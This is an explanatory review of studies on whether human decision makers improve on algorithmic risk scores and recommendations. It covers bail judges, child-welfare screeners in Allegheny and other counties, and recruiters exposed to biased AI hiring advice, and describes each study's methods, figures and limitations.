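Kleinberg and co-authors reported in 2018 that a machine-learning model could substantially outperform bail judges working alone. Their result left open whether a judge who can see and reject an algorithm's advice does better than the algorithm alone.

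Angelova and colleagues start by setting aside differences in leniency. Some judges override recommendations only because they want to release more people, which is a difference in policy and not in skill. So the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive number means that the judge's release decisions were less accurate than decisions based on the scores would have been. Only the algorithm's rate has missing outcomes, which the researchers estimate using other judges' cases. Judges in this city worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them largely by chance. One judge's low-scoring defendants should therefore resemble another's.

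Suppose a second, more lenient judge in the example releases all of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants in a similar group of 100, and 10 of those 80 get into trouble. The algorithm's misconduct rate at an 80 percent release rate is then 12.5 percent. The first judge's rate was 15 percent, so that judge's discretion added 2.5 percentage points.

Few real judges release every low-scoring defendant. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's release rate for these defendants against the defendants' misconduct rate, and extended the line to where a judge would release them all. They repeated this for a range of score cut-offs to match the release rates of different judges.

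### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool added up points for facts such as age and prior arrests, and recommended release for about 84 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain. Some of these overrides may have been unintended, because the researchers count anyone who couldn't pay money bail as detained, even if the judge expected them to pay.

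On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. Angelova and colleagues report the same pattern in the 2025 version of the study, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

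The comparison with a lottery rests on simple arithmetic. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that if all 1,000 had been released, 147 would have done so. Detaining the other 170 therefore prevented misconduct by only about 15 of them, or 9 percent. Among the people released, the rate was 16 percent, so on these figures the judges were detaining people who were safer than average.

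This part of the result is uncertain. The estimate of 147 has a margin of error of about 20 in either direction, so detention may have prevented misconduct by as many as 35 of the 170, or by none. The share of judges who did worse than a lottery could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. The comparison with the algorithm is more certain. When the researchers relied less on extending the line, they still found that at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share rose to 95 percent when they compared judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

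### What set the best judges apart

The best judges did not override the algorithm more or less often than the others. Experience, gender, race and political party did not predict performance either. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement: judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. An agency that monitored only override rates could not have told which judges were using their discretion well.

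Both groups of judges treated the facts behind the score in largely the same way but differed in how they used other information. Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that gave the score and details the algorithm ignored, such as a description of the charges and warnings from pretrial staff. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained warning signs that did predict it.

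Angelova and colleagues tested whether the extra information helped by building a model that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts behind the score. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they were getting something useful from the rest of the file. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so they would have made better decisions by weighing those facts in their usual way and ignoring everything else.

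Irrelevant events also affected the weaker judges more. One such event was hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case revealed almost nothing about later defendants. Yet over their next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct rates did not detectably improve.

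Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely than better judges to require money bail from defendants with the same score. The better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

These differences suggest possible causes but don't prove them. The better group is small, the survey covers fewer than half the judges, and judges weren't randomly assigned to consider mental health. The estimates for individual judges are also noisy, though performance in the first half of a judge's cases helped predict performance in the second half.

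### Are the judges aiming at something else?

An override that leads to more misconduct isn't a mistake if the judge knowingly accepted the risk for a good reason, as Virginia's judges may have done with young offenders. Angelova and colleagues say their method would be hard to apply to sentencing for this reason. They chose bail because the law in this city gives judges one aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low.

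Judges sometimes pursue aims the law doesn't allow, so the researchers tested several other aims, such as preventing violent crime while tolerating missed court dates. Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when only violent arrests counted, and 91 percent did worse when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society. The violent-crime test is also relevant to reputational cover, because a judge who fears blame should try hardest to avoid those cases. The weaker judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk.

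Another possibility is that judges deliberately favour certain groups. A judge who was lenient towards the young, for example, would seem to choose poorly across all defendants but could still choose accurately among young defendants. The researchers repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

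These tests rule out the simplest versions of the objection, but they check one trait at a time and don't cover everything a humane judge might consider. A judge who released people because they had small children at home, or would lose their jobs if jailed, could still look unskilled.

### A trial that favoured the human

The Dane County trial used chance more directly. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered bail cases in the order they arrived. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment's risk scores and recommendation in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports that the judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and that lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record.

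*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. In each case, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person in return for a written promise to come back. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of these cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. This figure directly measures the recommendation's net effect, which override rates can't do.

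Random assignment also lets researchers measure the effect of the advice despite the missing outcomes. Suppose 70 of every 100 people would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, with or without the printout. If the judge gives signature bonds to 52 of those 70 without advice and 55 with it, the number who face unnecessary bail falls from 18 to 15. The researchers can count the 52 and the 55, and they don't need to know the 70 because it is the same in both groups and cancels out when they subtract.

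The advice barely changed the overall numbers. In the preliminary data, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people without the advice and 705 of 948 with it. Of these, 211 people in the first group and 202 in the second were arrested again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's accuracy. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported similar final results. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share who got signature bonds fell from 58 to 45 percent when the advice was available. But across all cases, 28 percent of people were arrested again with the advice and 27 percent without it, and the time they spent in jail didn't change.

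Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The first is that the tool was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of people, in which case even perfect advice could not have prevented much crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with the tool would have led to more unnecessary bail. They got the same result with Llama 3, an open-source language model from 2024, when they gave it the facts behind the risk scores and asked it to decide. They didn't give the model the police account or the lawyers' arguments, and it is far behind current systems, so the result is weak evidence of what a modern AI with the full file would do.

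Whether the judge's decisions were worse than the tool's recommendations also depends on how much each kind of error matters. The judge's decisions were clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. When the two errors were weighted equally, the overall comparison was inconclusive. The tool's recommendations were not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

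### Why both results can be true

| | Mid-Atlantic city (Angelova and colleagues) | Dane County (Ben-Michael and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | 62 judges, estimated separately | All decisions analysed together |
| Choice | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Bad outcome | Missed court or new arrest | New arrest, in the main results |
| What the human is compared with | The scores, at the judge's own release rate | The tool's actual recommendations |
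| Weighing of errors | Avoided by holding the release rate fixed | Affects the result |

The most important difference is that Angelova and colleagues tested how well the scores rank people, whatever the cut-off, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations, including the cut-off that local officials had chosen. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still recommend worse decisions if its cut-off is poorly chosen.

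Imagine 100 defendants, 25 of whom would face a new arrest if released. A judge requires bail from 25 people, 8 of whom are risky, so there are 17 unnecessary bails and 17 missed risks, or 34 errors. A tool with a strict cut-off recommends bail for 40 people, 14 of whom are risky, so there are 26 unnecessary bails and 11 missed risks, or 37 errors. If officials moved the cut-off so that the tool recommended bail only for the 25 people with the highest scores, and 10 of them were risky, it would make 30 errors, fewer than the judge. The method used in the mid-Atlantic city would therefore favour the tool, while the one used in Dane County would favour the judge.

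A sister trial in Utah shows how much the local cut-off matters. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases involving the same assessment. It calculates scores the same way everywhere, but each place decides how to turn them into recommendations. The recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. Among people whose recommendation was release on a promise to return, the Utah judges required cash bail from about 80 percent without the advice and about 72 percent with it.

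Whether that change was an improvement depends on how much harm is attributed to bail and to crime. The more harm Imai and colleagues attributed to cash bail, the better the advice looked. They also argue that a judge needs to know whether bail would prevent a crime, which a risk score doesn't measure. Two people may be equally likely to commit a crime if released, but bail might stop one of them and have no effect on the other.

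The number of decision makers also matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues write of "the same human judge" deciding with and without the advice, while Danser and colleagues refer to commissioners in the plural. Neither paper gives results for individuals, so Dane County's decision makers may have been unusually capable, like the best tenth in the mid-Atlantic city, or a mix whose differences averaged out. They also had more information than judges who decided from a report before the hearing, and the tool they were compared with was weaker.

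### When a right to override protects anyone

The power to reject a recommendation protects defendants only if the judge has relevant information that the algorithm lacks and can use it well. In the mid-Atlantic city, good and bad judges read the same reports, so having the information was not enough. The problem also occurs in hiring, where a 2018 study found that managers who made more exceptions to a test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. Across many kinds of task, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) found that, on average, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

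It is hard to combine a person's judgment with an algorithm's, even where the two could do better together. An agency can't reserve overrides for its best judges, because estimates of individual judges' performance are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which of the people they released got into trouble, and adding to the algorithm the facts that good judges use. Adding those facts would improve the algorithm's advice but leave judges with less to contribute.

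Accountability is another reason to keep a person in charge. Imai (2025), in a talk also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, notes that people may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable" even when human decisions are not the best available. That is a coherent reason to give a judge the final say, but it doesn't make the decision any safer for the defendant. The accountable official may also let the tool settle the decision. In one Dane County hearing that PBS Wisconsin reported, a prosecutor's representative asked for $300 bail from a man who had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The official called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which favoured a signature bond.

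## Do child-welfare screeners catch the algorithm's mistakes?

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, followed their screening tool's wrong scores less often than its correct ones, though they didn't know the tool was broken. A software fault had made it display some wrong scores, and researchers later obtained the correct ones and checked how staff had responded. This case offers a clearer test than bail records, which rarely show whether a particular risk score was wrong. A low-risk defendant who misses court may simply be one of the few low-risk people who do.

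### From the call to the decision

Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help staff decide whether to investigate a report about a child. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, so staff have a choice only about other reports, which mostly concern neglect. The reports left to their discretion made up 85 percent of the referrals studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

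A screener questions the caller and looks up the family in a county database that covers earlier child-welfare cases, courts, jail and other services. The screener then runs the tool. For each child in the household, it estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

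The county has added a default decision at both ends of the scale. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the current rules in an April 2024 review of research on the tool. If the score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" message instead of the number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the screener sees a "low-risk protocol" message, and the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default. Closing a high-risk referral requires their explicit approval, but investigating a low-risk one does not. For all other referrals, the screener sees the number and there is no default.

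The first version of the tool had a similar automatic flag for high scores. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff followed it in 61 percent of cases between December 2016 and November 2018. Other early counts range from 63 to about 75 percent, depending on the months and cases included. The 2024 review says supervisors override the defaults "regularly" but gives no newer rate.

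### Wrong scores on real calls

The software fault made some database searches return zero even when there were matching records, so a family's history with child welfare could be left out of the calculation. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, and most of the wrong ones were too low.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those where staff had no choice.

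| Referrals | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Correct score high enough for a flag, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score high enough for a flag, after the tool | 71% |
| Flag displayed, correctly or not | 66% |
| Flag displayed by mistake | 57% |

Staff were less likely to investigate when the flag was a mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. The true difference between correct and mistaken flags is larger than 9 points, because the 66 percent includes the mistaken flags.

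Screeners also responded to scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, and only 15 percent of the second. The investigators hadn't seen the score, so this is some evidence that the screeners had picked out families who needed help.

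The study tests only whether screeners catch scores that are wrong because of incorrect inputs. It treats the score the model would have produced with the right inputs as correct, so the results don't show whether screeners notice when that score is also wrong for a family.

It is also hard to tell a screener who notices a wrong score from one who pays little attention to scores, because either would investigate a family with a worrying history whatever score was displayed. Among referrals whose correct score warranted a flag, staff investigated about the same share at every displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The displayed score seems to have made little difference in these cases.

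That makes the rise from 58 to 71 percent harder to explain. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute it to the tool, because they saw no sign of other policy changes at the time. But the county's 2019 summary lists several. For example, screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began recommending decisions. The county also changed its rules on which families must get a preliminary home visit. These changes may have caused some of the rise.

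The county didn't fix the fault until February 2019, two and a half years after the tool's launch, and screeners were unaware of it until then. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial also did not mention that their system had deteriorated, though the screeners were better than the physicians at resisting wrong advice in individual cases. An agency that relies on its staff to report a malfunctioning tool could go a long time without learning of the problem.

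### What the screeners could see

Screeners had the caller's account, which the tool didn't use, and they could open the county's records directly. The fault affected the tool's calculation but not those records, so a screener could still read about an earlier case that the tool had counted as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the results. The tool also displayed its scores without any explanation. A list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, but screeners who saw one might also have decided they didn't need to check the records.

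Many of the screeners in the study also had the advantage of having done the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) studied 76 screeners, of whom 11 had worked there before the launch, 16 were regular staff who started after it, and the rest were temporary. All three groups compensated to a similar degree for scores that were too low. When a referral had no flag, each group was about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate if the displayed score was too low than if it was correct, after adjusting for the details of the referral.

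Newer staff followed the score slightly more closely than experienced staff. Each extra point on the scale went with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in their chance of investigating, compared with 0.8 for experienced staff. The two groups did not differ in how they handled errors, which is reassuring, but the newer screeners had been there for less than two years and worked alongside colleagues who remembered the old system. Results might be different in an office where nobody has ever worked without the tool.

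All groups were much worse at offsetting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Overall, referrals with inflated scores were only about 4 percentage points less likely to be investigated than referrals with correct scores of the same size, and for referrals without a flag the difference was not statistically significant. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that inflated scores may be harder to spot, or that staff would rather investigate a safe family than miss a child in danger. History missing from a score is also easy to find in a file, while a screener who sees a high score and an unremarkable file may assume that the score reflects information the file lacks.

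Screeners have little chance to learn which of these judgements were right. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that before the tool was introduced, screeners never heard what happened to the families they had recommended investigating or leaving alone.

### Pressure to agree

The screening records don't show how free staff felt to disagree with the tool. Kawakami and co-authors observed and interviewed Allegheny screeners for a 2022 study, which the county summarises in its 2024 review. The screeners inferred what was happening in the family from the details of the allegation, and used this to decide whether to trust the score. But some felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also felt the county discounted their feedback.

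Although the county had trained them, screeners didn't know which facts the tool used or how much each one counted. Some ran it again with slightly different information to see how the score changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it. A screener without this knowledge can notice that a score doesn't fit the family but can't tell what went wrong, which may help explain why the fault lasted so long.

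The interviews are consistent with the override figures. Staff can feel pressure to agree with the algorithm and still reject about four in ten of its flags, and they might have rejected more without that pressure.

### Who narrowed the racial gap?

Two studies of the Allegheny tool credit different sources for reducing racial disparities, but both can be right because they make different comparisons. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a 2022 paper by Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors (a different team from Cheng and Chouldechova), credits the workers, based on a comparison between workers who have the tool and the tool deciding alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool because they compare workers who have it with workers who had no tool.

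Before the tool launched, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, to about 7.6. If the tool alone would have produced a gap of, for example, 15 points, then the workers and the tool would each have narrowed the other's gap to 7.6.

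Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. Their own comparison is better for judging whether a county should adopt such a tool. But a county thinking of making the tool's defaults harder to override needs to know what the tool would do with less human correction.

The racial gap narrowed mainly among high-risk referrals, where the default leaves less room for judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of Black children fell slightly and investigations of white children rose slightly. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether the additional white families needed investigating. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that decisions improved for both groups, because staff investigated fewer families whose children stayed at home and missed fewer whose children were later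 removed. But removal is an imperfect test of need, because it is also a decision by the agency and a court.

They also estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or almost half. For this estimate, they used abuse allegations as a comparison group, which the tool doesn't affect because the county must always investigate them. Screening decisions have no such comparison group, so the estimate for screening assumes that nothing else changed the treatment of Black and white families differently at the same time. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, were on the team that built the tool, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page.

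The software fault complicates such comparisons. Cheng and Chouldechova found that it inflated white children's scores more often than Black children's. Among referrals with the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate those involving Black children. Nearly all of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for the scoring errors.

### A trial in which workers didn't follow the score

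Before-and-after studies can't fully separate a tool's effects from those of other changes made at the same time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams of about six social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate, and the researchers randomised whether the teams could see a family's scores. The tool was similar to Allegheny's and gave scores from 1 to 20 based on past records, but it had no defaults and the teams were free to ignore it.

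Grimon and Mills used hospital records to follow 3,431 children referred in the first year, which allowed enough time for results to appear. Children whose teams could see the score later averaged 0.15 injury-related hospital admissions, compared with 0.21 for the others, a fall of 29 percent. The margin of error runs from about 6 to 51 percent. Cancer and COVID admissions didn't change, which suggests that families weren't simply avoiding hospitals.

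With the tool, the teams chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. They investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without the tool, and the share hardly changed at any level of the score. For example, a team that investigates three of ten families with a score of 20 can do better by choosing a different three.

The clearest evidence is that children whom the teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards when the team had seen the score. This suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent.

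Grimon and Mills think the score gave workers more time to consider the new allegation by summarising the family's long history. The teams' notes offer some support for this. Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words that distinguished past events from new ones. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. This effect is very different from the anchoring that laboratory studies look for.

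The explanation is less certain than the main result. Grimon and Mills chose the word categories after two more open-ended analyses of the notes had found no patterns, and the changes were small, about 4 percentage points each. They also hadn't planned to limit the hospital analysis to the first year, although the full sample gave similar results. And they can't rule out that a displayed score of any value would have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

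They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Workers with the tool did at least as well as this rule, even under assumptions that favoured the rule, but the difference could be due to chance. Under the rule, the county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own. For Black children, the racial gap in investigations was smaller when workers had the tool than when either workers or the rule decided alone. That fits both Allegheny results, but the full sample included only about 170 Black children, so the estimates are rough.

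### A trial in which they did

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some of them received a risk score along with the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

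Both trials found benefits when people kept the final say. In Northampton, decisions moved toward the score, while in Larimer, workers used the score to make better use of other information. The results may differ because the staff had different decisions to make. The Larimer teams had a fresh allegation that the score ignored, and the law sometimes determined how they had to handle it. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and they couldn't investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation didn't amount to abuse or neglect.

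The outcomes also differ. A fall in hospital admissions for injury is fairly direct evidence that children are safer, but a fall in new reports is weaker evidence because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting. The extra services may well have helped, but some of the fall in reports could reflect the extra placements.

### When staff are free to ignore the score

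Discretion may have a drawback if staff gradually stop responding to a tool. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that gave its screening teams a similar score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, only teams that met in the morning could see it. Haim and Vaithianathan report that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of those they did investigate to a less intrusive assessment. The score had no such effect on high-risk referrals.

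The researchers call these effects modest and report that they faded, although teams consulted the tool more over time. Perhaps workers had learned from the tool, or perhaps they looked at the score and did what they would have done anyway. Haim and Vaithianathan describe what they call an adherence paradox. A tool that staff can freely ignore may change nothing, but making it affect decisions may require a rule that limits their judgement. They suggest that agencies could presume that high scores warrant an investigation and ask teams to explain any exception, which would resemble Allegheny's high-risk default.

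The study is too weak to settle the question. Its abstract describes a difference-in-differences comparison, but its limitations section says the researchers couldn't make one because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon sessions before the launch. The morning and afternoon teams also handled different mixes of cases. After the launch, the morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals and the afternoon teams 37 percent, a difference about as large as the effect the study reports for low-risk referrals.

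Larimer's results also count against a stronger default there, such as requiring an investigation for every child with a score of 20. Grimon and Mills calculate that this rule would have increased investigations by a fifth. Once workers had the tool, the high-scoring children they chose not to investigate came to little more harm than average, so most of the extra investigations would have achieved little.

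### Objections and withdrawals

Critics of the Allegheny tool worry more about what the model does when it works as designed than about software faults. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) analysed it for the American Civil Liberties Union after the US Department of Justice raised concerns about its effect on parents with disabilities. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* explains that using county mental-health services, such as for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, could raise a parent's score. The parent had no way to remove that record, so the suspicion could be permanent. HRDAG also lists race among the factors in the score, but Rittenhouse and colleagues say the model does not use race as an input. A model can still reflect race indirectly, through records of poverty or earlier investigations.

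The county mainly replies that people make the decisions, and that they made worse ones without the tool. According to its 2024 review, screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and close one in four of the highest-risk ones. In the review, the county also argues that the usual alternative, a checklist that workers fill in by hand, is less accurate. In California, about 75 percent of the children whom a predictive model rated very high risk later entered foster care, compared with 50 percent of an equally large group chosen by a common checklist. The county also cites an ethical review it received from two academics, who found the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than earlier methods.

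These replies reasonably defend the tool's average performance, but they don't help a parent whose old treatment record keeps raising the score. That parent depends on a screener to recognise that the score is too high, and Allegheny's screeners offset inflated scores the least. The comparison is imperfect because those scores came from a software fault, not from a model that counts disability as a sign of danger. Still, it gives little reason to expect human review to correct the problem.

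Families and advocates have broader objections. In a 2022 study by Stapleton and co-authors, 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others said that such tools extend surveillance and repeat existing racism, and that the money would do more good if it went to families. In its review, the county replies that the participants hadn't seen the evidence on racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about child welfare in general. But evidence that a tool has narrowed a racial gap doesn't address the objection that the agency investigates too many families.

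Oregon dropped a similar tool in 2022. Grimon and Mills link the decision to concerns that such algorithms widen inequality. Other agencies have continued to adopt them, and Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties use them, according to the 2024 review. An agency that withdraws a tool still has to decide which families to investigate. In Larimer County, when workers decided without the tool, Black children with low scores were far more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children.

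## Do recruiters correct biased recommendations or copy them?

Allegheny's screeners could resist some wrong scores because they had the caller's account and the county's records. A recruiter sorting job applications often has only a résumé and about a minute to read it. In one large experiment, people choosing whom to interview reproduced the racial preferences of a simulated AI system almost exactly. In another, hiring and lending professionals mostly ignored an AI system's advice, but their choices still shifted towards its bias. But in field studies, managers who overrule a good hiring test tend to end up with worse employees.

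### Where algorithms enter hiring

Employers use algorithms to rank applicants, filter out those below a threshold, and score tests and interviews. More than 80 percent of American employers use AI tools somewhere in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, offers several such features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three that job applicants are challenging in court. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to reconsider.

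Most employers say that a person reviews each application before it is rejected. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. But that review may be limited when software has ranked the applicants. A recruiter who starts at the top of the list and stops after finding enough good candidates never reads the applications at the bottom, even though the software has not formally rejected anyone.

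Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply for a job, half from each of two groups, and a filter passes 120 people from the first group and 80 from the second. A recruiter who interviews one in ten of those, without any bias, will see 12 people from the first group and 8 from the second. The recruiter can't correct the imbalance without knowing who is missing. A bail judge hears about every defendant and can override the recommendation in any case, but nobody can override a hiring filter for an applicant whose file never reaches a person.

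### Copying a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues studied the more favourable situation, in which a person sees every candidate. They had 528 Americans from an online research panel screen applicants for 16 occupations. Half were high-status, well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status jobs such as housekeeper. Many participants had a little hiring experience, but they were not working recruiters. The researchers used fictional résumés and set the "AI" recommendations in advance.

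Each participant made four selections, with four minutes each time to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any selection that included him. Each of the remaining 1,526 selections therefore had two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers measured how often the two were white.

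Participants made the first selection without advice. For the other three, they received neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates and used that level for the moderate bias. Some participants saw this bias, and others saw it reversed. The severely biased advice recommended candidates from only one group.

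| Simulated advice | Share of advice favouring white candidates (high-status / low-status jobs) | White majority chosen, high-status jobs | White majority chosen, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% / 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% / 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% / 24% | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% | 85% |
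| Only non-white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Without advice or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased advice, they chose the group the AI favoured at a rate within about 6 percentage points of the AI's, whichever group that was. They followed severely biased advice slightly less closely, but still went along with it 85 to 91 percent of the time.

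Participants who afterwards called the recommendations unimportant had still shifted their choices by an average of 49 percentage points when severely biased advice went against common stereotypes about race and status. When the severe bias matched those stereotypes, they shifted by only 4 points. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of smaller groups, so the difference may not hold up. Still, the 49-point shift is a reason to doubt people's accounts of how much a recommendation influenced them.

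The experiment gave participants little reason to reject the advice. All four serious candidates were equally good, so a participant could reasonably use the recommendation to break a tie, and nothing in any one file showed that it was wrong. Copying it was therefore not automation bias in the strict sense. Participants could detect the bias only as a pattern across recommendations, and each saw just two biased sets. They were also paid a flat fee, so they earned no more for choosing carefully. A recruiter who sees hundreds of recommendations has more chance to notice a pattern, but real candidates differ in so many ways that it may also be harder to see.

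Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Some participants took an implicit-association test before screening résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, in this case to detect unconscious associations between race and status. Some employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took the test first selected Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13 percent more often. The University of Washington's own account of the study describes this as a 13 percent drop in bias and suggests that companies might benefit from such tests.

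That is too strong, because none of the specific comparisons behind the 13 percent figure was statistically significant, although the order of the tasks did have a significant effect on how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs overall. The researchers also didn't report that people who took the test first were less likely to follow biased advice. Participants' test scores didn't help predict their choices either.

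### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment with human-resources and banking professionals, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 of these professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan.

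The applicants were real people, but the jobs and loans were made up. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had each spent five minutes adding up numbers and had decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The professionals later earned more if they picked applicants who had done well at the addition or repaid more. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

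The researchers trained working machine-learning models on the applicants' results, so the AI advice was less artificial than in the Washington experiment. A "fair" version did not use gender or nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men strongly and Germans mildly. The researchers randomly assigned each professional to one of these systems or to no AI, and told those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic contributed to it.

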